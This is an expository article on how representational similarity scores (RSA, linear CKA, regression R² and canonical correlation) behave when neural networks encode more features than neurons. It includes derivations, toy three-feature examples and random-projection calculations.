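# How RSA, CKA and Linear Regression Compare Neural Networks That Encode More Features Than Neurons

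## Features, neurons and three ways of scoring similarity

Representational similarity is the degree to which two neural systems respond alike internally to the same inputs. They may be two artificial networks, two layers of one network, or a network and a brain region. Researchers present the same stimuli, such as photographs or sentences, to both systems, record the activity each stimulus produces, and calculate a single number for how similar the two recordings are. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) wanted such a number to find out whether networks of one design learn the same thing from different random starting points, which layers correspond across different designs, and how much the training data matter. Neuroscientists use the same family of scores to compare brain areas, individuals and species, and to compare brains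 with artificial networks.

A neuron here is one measured unit, either a unit in a network layer or a cell recorded with an electrode. With m neurons, the response to one stimulus is a list of m numbers, the activity vector y, and the responses to d stimuli form a table Y with m rows and d columns. These unprocessed recordings are the raw activations. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that the neurons of two networks have no direct correspondence, even when both networks have the same number, so the rows of their tables do not match up. Shuffling the neurons of one network changes nothing of interest, but an entry-by-entry comparison with the original will show a large difference.

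### More features than neurons

A feature is one variable that a system encodes, such as whether the thing in a picture is red. It is harder to say what should count as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered any function of the input, then any property that a human can understand, but preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular. The mathematics requires only a list z of n numbers for each stimulus, one per feature.

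The usual assumption is that features drive neurons linearly. Each feature has a direction, which says how strongly it pushes each neuron up or down, and the system's response is the sum of these directions, each weighted by the value of its feature:

y = Az

The projection matrix A has m rows and n columns, and its columns are the feature directions. The features may be complicated functions of the pixels or words; only the step from features to neurons has to be linear. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as being in superposition when this equation holds with m smaller than n, so that the system linearly encodes more features than it has neurons.

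Suppose a system of two neurons encodes three features, red, round and moving. If the horizontal axis of a graph shows the first neuron's activity and the vertical axis shows the second's, every response is a point on the graph. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. The red arrow ends at (1, 0), the round arrow at (−0.5, 0.87) and the moving arrow at (−0.5, −0.87). A stimulus that is only red produces a response at the tip of the red arrow. A stimulus that is red and moving produces a response at the sum of the red and moving arrows, (0.5, −0.87).

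Three arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the features interfere. The response to a purely red stimulus measures −0.5 along the round arrow, even though nothing round is present. A stimulus that is equally red, round and moving lands on the origin, as a blank stimulus does. Superposition is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. A decoder that exploits this sparsity can then often recover z from y.

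The feature Gram matrix, G = AᵀA, is an n-by-n table of inner products between feature directions, and its off-diagonal entries measure the interference. For the triangle of arrows, G has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else.

The same three features can be arranged in two neurons in other ways. For example, red can point right, round left and moving up. Red and round then share the first neuron with opposite signs, and moving has the second neuron to itself. The entry of G for red and round is −1, and the entries for moving with each of the other two are 0. We can call the earlier arrangement the triangle system and this one the paired system. They encode the same features but have different G matrices. Rotating the triangle changes both neurons' responses to almost every stimulus but leaves G unchanged, because rotation preserves the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them.

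### Where the idea came from

Liu and colleagues cite Paul Smolensky's 1990 paper for the idea of superposition. That paper is about how neural networks, then called connectionist systems, can represent symbolic structures. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on the linear structure of word senses when they discuss single units that respond to several independent features. Elhage and colleagues started instead from puzzling neurons in image and language models. They related superposition to compressed sensing in mathematics and to population codes in neuroscience, and did not claim to have invented the idea.

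Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks, which they trained to pass five features through two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) at the output. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, like red and round in the paired system. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. A purely linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the tidy geometry would. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained larger toy models on 1,000 features and found that they tended to represent the more frequent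 features with longer vectors.

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Polysemanticity is common. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. Superposition would explain this, but so would other things. For example, if a system has two features and two neurons, the features' arrows can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but there is no superposition, because a rotation can restore one feature per neuron. No rotation can do that for the triangle. The common similarity scores are mostly unaffected by rotation, so polysemanticity that comes only from rotation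 does not lower them, while superposition can.

### The three scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids matching neurons by comparing pairs of stimuli. For each system the researcher builds a stimulus similarity matrix M, whose entry for stimuli i and j is the inner product of the two responses, and then correlates the entries above the diagonal in one matrix with those in the other:

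Mᵢⱼ = ⟨yᵢ, yⱼ⟩

RSA = corr(M₁, M₂), taken over all pairs i < j

The score is high when pairs of stimuli that produce similar responses in one system also do so in the other. M, which has one row per stimulus, is easy to confuse with G, which has one row per feature. Anyone with recordings can compute M, but computing G requires knowing the feature directions.

RSA can be computed in several ways. Liu and colleagues use inner products and Pearson correlation, as above. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), the neuroscientists who introduced RSA in 2008 filled the matrices with Pearson correlations between response patterns, then compared the matrices using Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order. They also suggested filling the matrices with distances, such as Euclidean distance. These choices can change the score considerably.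 For example, when the triangle system and the paired system are shown four stimuli (one only red, one only round, one only moving and one blank), their RSA score is 0.45 with inner products and Pearson correlation, 0.84 with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation, and 0.95 with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation. Four stimuli are very few, and the gaps may be smaller in real data, but RSA values from papers that use different methods are not on the same scale.

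Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment with a linear kernel, also starts from inner products between responses. The researcher first centres each neuron by subtracting its mean over the stimuli, computes K = YᵀY for each system from the centred table, and takes

CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(tr(K₁²) · tr(K₂²))

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. In *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) this appears as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, each treated as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues give a second reading of the numerator: up to a constant factor, it equals the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron of one system and every neuron of the other. Comparing stimuli and comparing neurons are thus, for this score, the same computation. For the triangle and paired systems,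 with the same four stimuli, linear CKA is 0.88.

The third approach is to predict. A linear regression finds the matrix W that best turns the activity of the first system into that of the second, and the regression score is the share of variance that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − min over W of ‖Y₂ − WY₁‖² / ‖Y₂‖²

Again both tables are centred, and ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means that every neuron in the second system is a weighted sum of neurons in the first. Some studies report the correlation between predicted and actual activity instead of R². Williams and colleagues stress that regression scores, unlike RSA and CKA scores, depend on which system is used to predict the other. Predicting the paired system from the triangle system gives 0.97, and the reverse gives 0.94.

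None of these figures is 1, though the two systems encode the same three features and respond to the same four stimuli.

### Which changes leave each score alone

Each score is invariant to some changes in a system's activity, meaning that those changes leave the score the same. Three changes matter most. The first is rotating or reflecting the neuron axes, which includes reordering the neurons. The second is multiplying all activity by one factor. The third and broadest is any invertible linear mixing, in which each new neuron is a weighted sum of the old ones and the old ones can be recovered.

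| Score | Rotation of the neuron axes | Rescaling by one factor | Any invertible linear mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA on inner products or Euclidean distances | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| RSA on Pearson correlations between responses | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Regression R² | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged for the predictor, changes for the target |

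Rotation preserves inner products and distances between responses, so any score built on them stays the same. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) makes this argument for both RSA and CKA, and adds that a common scale factor drops out in the last step of each, which is normalization in CKA and correlation in RSA. Pearson correlation between two responses can change under rotation, because it subtracts each response's average over neurons, and that average depends on the choice of axes. More general mixing can also change the scores. For example, doubling the activity of one neuron and leaving the others alone can change the angles between responses, and with them RSA and linear CKA.

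Mixing the neurons of the predicting system doesn't change the regression score, because the fitted matrix W absorbs the inverse of the mixing and the predictions stay the same. R² does change if the target's neurons are mixed, since this alters how much each part of the target's activity counts towards the total variance. Kornblith and colleagues record this one-sided invariance in their table, while Klabunde and colleagues mark regression as not invariant to mixing. The two are consistent, because Klabunde and colleagues define invariance as tolerance of changes to both systems at once. The regression row also holds only for R² pooled over all target neurons, as an average of neuron-by-neuron correlations can change even when the target is only rotated.

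Researchers disagree about how much a similarity score should ignore. In 2017, Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued that it should be invariant to any invertible mixing of neurons, because the next layer of a network can undo the mixing without changing what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections. First, once a system has as many neurons as there are stimuli, a score with this invariance gives the same result for any such system whose responses are linearly independent. A related problem appears in the toy example. Without the blank stimulus, regression between the triangle and paired systems is perfect in both directions, because a linear map can carry any triangle of points onto any other after centring. Second, a score with this invariance ignores the relative size of directions in activity space, even though networks trained from different starting points tend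 to agree on the largest ones and training itself is sensitive to scale. Kornblith and colleagues settled on invariance to rotation and uniform rescaling, which linear CKA has.

This dispute is about which changes to the neurons should count. Superposition creates a problem that neither side's choice solves. The triangle system gives no response when all three features are equally active, and the paired system gives none when red and round are equally active and nothing moves. Each system responds to the input that silences the other, so no rotation or other invertible mixing of neurons can turn one into the other. Liu and colleagues proved that, for many stimuli and features with simple statistics, RSA and linear CKA depend only on the two systems' matrices G. They conclude that similarity between patterns of neural activity is separate from similarity between sets of features, not that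 the scores are defective. Anyone who reads a score of 0.88 therefore has to ask whether it measures how far the systems share the same features or how far they share the same linear arrangement of them.

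## Why RSA and linear CKA compare projections

Liu and colleagues derived one limit for both scores. White features have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation with each other. If the features are white and there are many stimuli, RSA and linear CKA both approach

tr(G₁G₂) / √(tr(G₁²) · tr(G₂²))

where G₁ and G₂ are the feature Gram matrices of the two systems. The individual stimuli drop out of this formula, and the neurons matter only through the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them.

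### The derivation

The proof assumes that both systems respond linearly to a shared list of n features, each system through its own projection matrix. If a system lacks a feature, its matrix has a column of zeros for that feature. The stimuli are independent draws from one distribution, and we can choose units so that every feature has variance 1.

For RSA, we start by writing an entry of the stimulus similarity matrix in terms of the features. Since y = Az,

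Mᵢⱼ = yᵢᵀyⱼ = zᵢᵀAᵀAzⱼ = zᵢᵀGzⱼ

RSA correlates these entries over pairs of different stimuli. Their average is zero, because the two stimuli are independent and their features have zero mean. The covariance between the two systems' entries is therefore the average of the product

(zᵢᵀG₁zⱼ)(zⱼᵀG₂zᵢ)

The second factor is the second system's entry with i and j swapped, which has the same value because G₂ is symmetric. When we average over j with stimulus i fixed, only zⱼzⱼᵀ varies. This is the n-by-n matrix of products between the features of stimulus j. For white features it averages to the identity matrix, so the product becomes zᵢᵀG₁G₂zᵢ. Averaging over i in the same way gives the covariance, tr(G₁G₂). The same calculation with each system paired with itself gives the variances, tr(G₁²) and tr(G₂²). Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the formula.

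The argument for linear CKA is shorter. Let Z be the table of feature values, with n rows and d columns. With many stimuli, centring changes almost nothing, because the features already have zero mean, so K = YᵀY = ZᵀGZ and the numerator is

tr(K₁K₂) = tr(ZᵀG₁ZZᵀG₂Z) = tr(ZZᵀG₁ZZᵀG₂) ≈ d² tr(G₁G₂)

The middle step moves the last factor to the front, which doesn't change the trace. The last step uses whiteness again, in the form ZZᵀ ≈ dI, where I is the identity matrix. The denominator contains the same d², so the two cancel.

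The covariances between the two systems' neurons give the same numerator. When the features are white, the matrix of these covariances is A₁A₂ᵀ, and the sum of its squared entries is tr(G₁G₂).

Because G₁ and G₂ are symmetric, tr(G₁G₂) is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The formula is therefore the cosine between the two matrices, each flattened into a vector. It equals 1 only when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, which means that the feature directions in both systems have the same angles between them and the same relative lengths.

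Suppose neither system has interference, so all feature directions are at right angles and have length 1. G then has a 1 on the diagonal for each feature the system encodes and 0 everywhere else. The score's numerator is the number of shared features, and its denominator is the geometric mean of the two feature counts. This ratio is the feature overlap, u. Two systems with ten features each, five of them shared, have u = 0.5, and two systems with identical features have u = 1. Deflation is a drop in the score below u. Liu and colleagues summarize their result by saying that the scores depend on the Gram matrices and not on the features. This is slightly too strong even for white features, because A has a zero column for each feature a system lacks, and so G also depends on which features are missing.

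### Three features in two neurons

The triangle system puts red, round and moving 120 degrees apart, and the paired system puts them at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The table compares their G matrices entry by entry. The figures in it and the scores that follow are hand calculations from the formula, not published results.

| Entries of G | Triangle system | Paired system | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
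| Each feature with itself (3 entries) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red with round (2 entries) | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Red with moving (2 entries) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Round with moving (2 entries) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The squared entries add up to 4.5 for the triangle system and 5 for the paired system. The score is 4/√(4.5 × 5) = 0.84, even though the features are identical and u = 1.

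Rotating the triangle system's neurons leaves G unchanged, so the score between the rotated and unrotated versions is 1. Relabelling the arrows can lower the score. In a second paired system, red and moving point in opposite directions and round has a neuron to itself. This system has the same three arrows as the first paired system, but they represent different features. Only the diagonal products are nonzero, so the score between the two paired systems is 3/5 = 0.60. The score depends on which features interfere with each other, and that can differ even when the arrows are arranged identically.

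We can also compare both systems with a third that has three neurons, one for each feature, and therefore no superposition. Its G is the identity matrix. The triangle system scores 0.82 against this third system, and the paired system scores 0.77. The triangle and paired systems are more similar to each other than either is to the third.

### Features that are not white

Real features are rarely white. Some vary much more than others, and some occur together, as wheels and roads do in photographs. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, with their variances on the diagonal. In the derivation above, the average of zⱼzⱼᵀ is then Σ instead of the identity matrix, and the limit becomes

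tr(ΣG₁ΣG₂) / √(tr(ΣG₁ΣG₁) · tr(ΣG₂ΣG₂))

This explains why the white formula gives 0.84 for the triangle and paired systems, while linear CKA gave 0.88 on the four earlier stimuli (one for each feature and a blank). The features in those stimuli are not white, because a stimulus with one feature lacks the other two. Each feature has variance 3/16, and each pair has covariance −1/16. Putting these values into Σ gives 0.88 exactly. RSA on the same stimuli was much lower, at 0.45, partly because RSA on raw inner products has no centring step and partly because it omits the diagonal of the matrix. Omitting the diagonal has a large effect when there are only four stimuli.

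If the features are uncorrelated but have unequal variances, the formula multiplies each entry of G₁ and G₂ by the standard deviations of its two features. The product of a feature's two diagonal entries is therefore weighted by the square of its variance. If moving has ten times the variance of red or round, the score between the triangle and paired systems rises to 0.95, and with a hundred times the variance it is above 0.99, even though the arrows are unchanged. The score rises because the dominant feature occupies a single direction in each system, and rotation, which doesn't affect the score, can align any two directions.

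Doubling the length of a feature's arrow has the same effect as doubling the feature's standard deviation, because the neurons' activity depends only on the product of the two. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained on two yes-or-no classifications of the same input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. If the two lie along perpendicular directions, this tenfold difference in variance becomes roughly a hundredfold difference in their contributions to linear CKA. As a result of the same imbalance, when Lampinen and colleagues compared networks with RSA, the network trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks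 trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard one.

Scores can also be low only because two systems weight the same features differently. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA on raw activations can stay below 1 even when two systems share the same essential core of features, because rescaling or duplicating parts of the activity changes the weight of each shared component. For example, one system might have two identical neurons for red and one for round, while the other has one for red and two for round. With white features, the diagonals of their G matrices are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The score is 4/5 = 0.80, even though neither system has superposition and red and round are at right angles in both.

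Kornblith and colleagues expressed the same weighting in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions in a system's activity ordered by how much variance they carry. Linear CKA compares every component of one system with every component of the other and weights each comparison by the product of their variances. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to increase its similarity to recordings from monkeys, as measured by a chosen score. When they maximized linear CKA, the data acquired the largest principal component of the recordings early and the second largest only when the score was already high. The second component appeared much sooner when they maximized angular Procrustes, a score based on the best rotation of one dataset onto the other. For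 one of five datasets, they could raise CKA almost to its maximum while the optimized data still carried less information about the monkey's task than the recordings did.

The claim that RSA and linear CKA measure projections "not features" therefore assumes that the features are white. In general, the scores depend on AΣ^(1/2), the projection multiplied by a square root of the feature covariance. We could always redefine the features to be white and absorb Σ^(1/2) into A without changing the recordings, but Σ depends on the stimuli. Showing the same two networks a different set of pictures changes Σ and can change the score, even though the networks stay the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs leave out the correlations between real features, but they expect the qualitative conclusions to hold. This is reasonable when the variance is spread over many features, but much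 less so when a few shared features dominate, since those can push the score towards 1 under almost any projection.

### RSA on distances

The derivation above covers RSA on inner products but not RSA on distances. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA on distances and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. A shorter account by Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, starts from the squared Euclidean distance between two responses:

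Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Kᵢᵢ is the squared size of the response to stimulus i, so it is constant along row i of the matrix, and Kⱼⱼ is constant down column j. Centring the matrix makes every row and column sum to zero, which removes both terms and leaves −2 times the centred K. The factor of −2 cancels when we take the cosine between two such matrices, and the result is linear CKA. This holds for any number of stimuli and any features. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses this equivalence to extend results about CKA to centred RSA.

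Most researchers who use distances, however, do not centre the matrices, so the size terms remain. Williams points out that with three stimuli in two dimensions, the cosine between uncentred matrices of squared distances is at least 1/3, even when CKA is 0. For example, one neuron might respond to three stimuli with 1, −1 and 0, and a neuron in another system with 1, 1 and −2. The responses are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Their cosine is 1/3 and their Pearson correlation is −1.

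With many stimuli, the disagreement depends on how the features are distributed. If the features are white and Gaussian (each follows a bell curve independently of the others), the Pearson correlation between squared distances approaches the same formula as the other two scores. If they are sparse, the size terms add a large contribution.

### Random projections and the part that is not superposition

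To see how large deflation can be in bigger systems, suppose two systems each encode all n features in m neurons. We draw each system's projection matrix A independently at random, with Gaussian entries of mean 0 and variance 1/m. This assumption is convenient because we can then calculate the expected score in a few lines.

Each diagonal entry of G is the squared length of an arrow, with mean 1 and variance 2/m. Each off-diagonal entry has mean 0 and variance 1/m. In the numerator, tr(G₁G₂), the n diagonal products average 1 each, and the off-diagonal products average 0 because interference in one system is independent of interference in the other. The expected numerator is therefore n.

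In the denominator each system meets its own interference, and squares cannot cancel. The expected value of tr(G²) is

n(1 + 2/m) + n(n − 1)/m = n(m + n + 1)/m

Dividing n by this gives an approximate score of

m/(m + n + 1)

This formula is approximate because it divides one average by another, but with hundreds of features the numerator and denominator both stay close to their averages. With n = 1,000 features, the score is about 0.09 for 100 neurons, 0.33 for 500 neurons and 0.50 for 1,000 neurons. When features have unequal variances, their effective dimensionality replaces n. Effective dimensionality also affects the bias in CKA estimates from a subset of neurons, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*.

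With 1,000 neurons, the two systems score only half of what their shared features would give, even though there are as many neurons as features and nothing is compressed. A square Gaussian matrix is invertible with probability 1, so a linear decoder could recover every feature exactly. The score is lower because random arrows are not quite at right angles. A typical off-diagonal entry of G is only about 0.03 in size, but there are 999,000 of them, and their squares add up to about as much as the squares on the diagonal. To reach 0.9, each system would need about 9,000 neurons for the 1,000 features.

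So compression into too few neurons and non-orthogonal mixing of features both lower the score between two systems with random projections. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can separate these two causes. It finds weighted sums of one system's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's, so invertible linear mixing doesn't change the result. Kornblith and colleagues showed that for two systems with equally many neurons, the mean squared canonical correlation equals linear CKA after whitening each system's activity. For white features and the random projections above, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is m/n when m is no larger than n, because each system preserves a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional feature space.

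| Neurons, for 1,000 features | RSA and linear CKA | Mean squared canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At 100 neurons, almost all of the deflation comes from compression, so ignoring the mixing hardly reduces it. At 1,000 neurons, all of it comes from mixing. Liu and colleagues attribute the deflation of raw scores to superposition, which is fair for strongly compressed systems but overstated for systems with nearly as many neurons as features, at least if the projections are random.

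Linear CKA is still a better score than CCA for some purposes. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of the same design from different starting points and tested whether each layer's closest match in another network was the corresponding layer. It was 99.3 per cent of the time with linear CKA and 10.6 per cent with the mean squared canonical correlation. Linear CKA was useful there because it weights by variance, which also makes it sensitive to mixing.

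Another caution about the figures in the table is that real projections may be far from independent. Liu and colleagues mention that the tuning of visual neurons, from cells in the primary visual cortex to face-selective cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and species. Two systems with similar projections will have similar G matrices and little deflation.

The figures also assume many more stimuli than features. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the usual estimator behind CKA can inflate scores when stimuli are few. The inflation comes from the diagonal of K, which compares each stimulus with itself. For 1,000 Gaussian features randomly projected onto 100 neurons, we calculate an expected score of about 0.52 with 100 stimuli, 0.17 with 1,000 and 0.10 with 10,000. The score approaches 0.09 as more stimuli are added. An experiment with few stimuli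 could therefore hide much of the deflation. An unbiased version of CKA removes the inflation, and RSA on inner products avoids it by leaving out the diagonal.

### Why nearly preserved distances do not rescue RSA

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma seems to contradict these low scores. It states that a random projection into a modest number of dimensions approximately preserves all the distances within a set of points. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points and does not depend on the original number of dimensions. If two systems both preserve the distances between stimuli, their distance matrices should agree.

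In *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte simulated 1,024 neurons responding to 100 stimuli and measured them through random projections, among other methods. Distances computed from as few as 50 measurement channels correlated highly with the true distances.

The lemma limits the error in each distance relative to that distance, but a correlation depends on how the errors compare with the differences between distances. With 100 neurons, a Gaussian projection changes each squared distance by about √(2/100), or 14 per cent. If the stimuli have 1,000 independent Gaussian features, their true squared distances vary by only about √(2/1,000), or 4.5 per cent, because random points in a high-dimensional space are generally almost equally far apart. The errors are therefore small enough to satisfy the lemma but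 too large for the projected distances to show which pairs are closer together. The errors in the two systems are independent, so the correlation between their distance matrices is about 0.045²/(0.045² + 0.14²), or 0.09 again.

Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte simulated the responses of 1,024 neurons, but the 100 points came from a mixture of Gaussian distributions in only five dimensions, which the simulation then rotated into the larger space. For a single Gaussian in five dimensions, squared distances vary by about 63 per cent, so a 14 per cent disturbance does little harm. With n = 5 and m = 100, m/(m + n + 1) is 0.94. The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on the number of dimensions over which the stimuli actually vary.

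Sparse features are an exception, but only for uncentred distances. Suppose each of the 1,000 features is independently active in 1 per cent of stimuli and takes a Gaussian value when active. Some stimuli then have many strongly active features and others have few, so squared distances vary by about 39 per cent. By the same arithmetic, RSA on uncentred squared distances would score about 0.87 with 100 neurons, while linear CKA in the limit of many stimuli stays at 0.09. The difference comes entirely from the size terms Kᵢᵢ and Kⱼⱼ. In this idealized case they reflect shared features, because an active feature enlarges the response of every system that encodes it. With real stimuli, other properties, such as a picture's contrast, could also enlarge responses generally, and a high score might then reflect contrast instead of shared features.

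## What linear regression loses and sparse recovery can keep

Linear regression should be less sensitive than RSA or linear CKA to how features are mixed across neurons, because the fitted map can undo invertible mixing in the predictor. But when a system has fewer neurons than features, there are some weighted sums of the features that no linear map can recover.

### The part of the target that a linear map can reach

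Suppose the first system predicts the second. Least squares gives the best map as W = Y₂Y₁ᵀ(Y₁Y₁ᵀ)⁻¹. Liu and colleagues substitute Y₁ = A₁Z and Y₂ = A₂Z and assume white features and many stimuli, so that ZZᵀ ≈ dI. The factor d cancels, which leaves

W = A₂A₁ᵀ(A₁A₁ᵀ)⁻¹

R² = 1 − ‖A₂ − WA₁‖² / ‖A₂‖²

The inverse exists as long as no neuron in the first system is a weighted sum of the others.

Each row of A₁ lists the weights with which the features drive one neuron. If we add up neurons with some weights, we add up their rows with the same weights. The results fill a space of m₁ dimensions, the row space of A₁, inside the n-dimensional space of all possible feature weightings. Regression splits each target neuron's row into a part inside this space, which it predicts perfectly, and a part at right angles to it, which it cannot predict at all. In symbols, WA₁ = A₂P, where P = A₁ᵀ(A₁A₁ᵀ)⁻¹A₁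 keeps the first part and removes the second. The score becomes

R² = tr(PG₂) / tr(G₂)

The target's whole Gram matrix matters here, but the predictor matters only through its row space.

In the triangle system, the two neurons have weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87). Each set sums to zero, and the row space consists of all weightings that sum to zero. One neuron of the paired system has weights (1, −1, 0), which also sum to zero, so the triangle system predicts it perfectly. The other responds only to moving, with weights (0, 0, 1). The nearest weighting that sums to zero is (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), which captures two-thirds of this neuron's variance. Since the two neurons have variances 2 and 1, R² = (2 + 2/3)/3 = 0.89. In the other direction, R² is 0.83 because no linear combination of the paired system's neurons equals the sum of red and round.

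The four stimuli used earlier gave R² values of 0.97 and 0.94 for the same two directions. Those features were not white. The sum of all three features, which the triangle system misses, varied only a quarter as much as the other directions in feature space, so missing it lowered R² less. The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. For white features, averaging the two neurons' separate R² values gives 0.83 instead of 0.89, and the average correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.91.

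### Random projections again

If A₁ is random and Gaussian, its row space is equally likely to point in any direction. Projecting a row of the target's projection matrix onto that space keeps, on average, a fraction m₁/n of the row's squared length, so the expected R² is m₁/n when m₁ ≤ n. This holds for any number of target neurons and any arrangement of features in the target, provided that the target's projection matrix is independent of A₁.

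For systems of equal size, the mean squared canonical correlation also has an expected value of m/n. When the sizes differ, Kornblith and colleagues divide the sum of squared correlations by the smaller number of neurons, and the expected value becomes the larger number of neurons divided by n. The table gives our calculations for two systems that encode the same 1,000 white features.

| Neurons in first system | Neurons in second system | R², first predicts second | R², second predicts first | Mean squared canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
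|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Like the canonical correlation, R² isolates the loss due to compression, but it reflects only the predictor's compression. In the last row, the two systems score 0.10 in one direction and 1.00 in the other, and the canonical correlation matches the higher score. If a researcher used several such systems to predict one set of recordings, the system with the most neurons would score highest, even if all of them encoded the same features.

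Studies that report correlations instead of R² will show less deflation. The correlation for each target neuron is the square root of its R², so with 100 neurons the correlation is about 0.32, while R² is 0.10.

We can also let the systems share only some of their features. If the first system encodes l₁ features, the second encodes l₂, and they share l₁₂, the expected R² for random projections is about

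(m₁/l₁) × (l₁₂/l₂)

The first factor is the predictor's compression, and the second is the share of the target's features that the predictor also has. A score of 0.5 could mean either that the two systems have identical features and the predictor has half as many neurons as features, or that the predictor is uncompressed but has only half of the target's features.

All of these values apply only when there are many more stimuli than neurons. Suppose 500 neurons encode 1,000 Gaussian features, so that R² approaches 0.50 as the number of stimuli grows. With 1,000 stimuli, we calculate that ordinary least squares would give an R² of about 0.75 on the stimuli used for fitting and about 0 on new ones. With 10,000 stimuli, these would be about 0.53 and 0.47. Researchers often reduce this overfitting with ridge regression, which penalizes large entries in W.

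### High CKA implies high R², but not the reverse

*Contravariance Theory* proves a one-way relation between linear CKA and ridge regression, in which a CKA close to 1 guarantees a high regression R². When CKA is close to 1, the two centred stimulus similarity matrices nearly match after rescaling, so a rotation and a common scale factor must bring one system's activity close to the other's. Regression can fit that map or a better one.

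The proof assumes that the predictor has no more neurons than the target. It also assumes that regression can fit any linear map plus a constant, so strictly it covers ridge regression only when the penalty is negligible. It does not depend on the assumptions about hard tasks and minimal networks that the paper's main theorems require.

The guarantee is useful only when CKA is extremely close to 1. For example, suppose two systems share one feature with variance 10, and each also has 100 features of its own with variance 0.1, all at right angles. CKA squares the variances, so the shared feature dominates and the score is 100/101, or 0.99. R² uses the unsquared variances, so it is only 0.50, because the unshared features carry half of the target's variance.

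The reverse implication fails, because two systems can predict each other perfectly by linear regression and still have a low CKA score. The paper's counterexample is the earlier pair of systems with duplicated neurons for red and round, but with M copies instead of two. Their linear CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which falls from 0.80 for two copies to 0.20 for ten and approaches 0 as M grows. Both systems can even feed the same output to the next layer. A low CKA score is therefore weak evidence that regression would fit poorly.

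Under superposition, both scores can also be low. The paper's main theorems assume that a linear map plus a constant relates the two systems, exactly or approximately. Two heavily compressed systems with different row spaces generally have no such map between them, even if their features are identical.

### How sparsity makes features recoverable

A system in superposition gives the same response to infinitely many lists of feature values, but if few features are active, we can often tell which list produced the response.

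Suppose exactly one of the three features is active in each stimulus, with value 1 or −1 at equal odds. The triangle system then has a different response for each of the six cases, so a lookup table can recover the features exactly. From the features we can also calculate the paired system's activity exactly. Linear regression from the triangle system to the paired system reaches an R² of only 0.89, and this loss comes entirely from the restriction to linear maps. In the other direction, no decoder can recover everything, because the paired system has only four possible responses. For example, red at 1 and round at −1 both produce (1, 0). The best prediction in such a case is the average of the triangle system's two possible responses, which gives an overall R² of 0.83, the same as linear regression.

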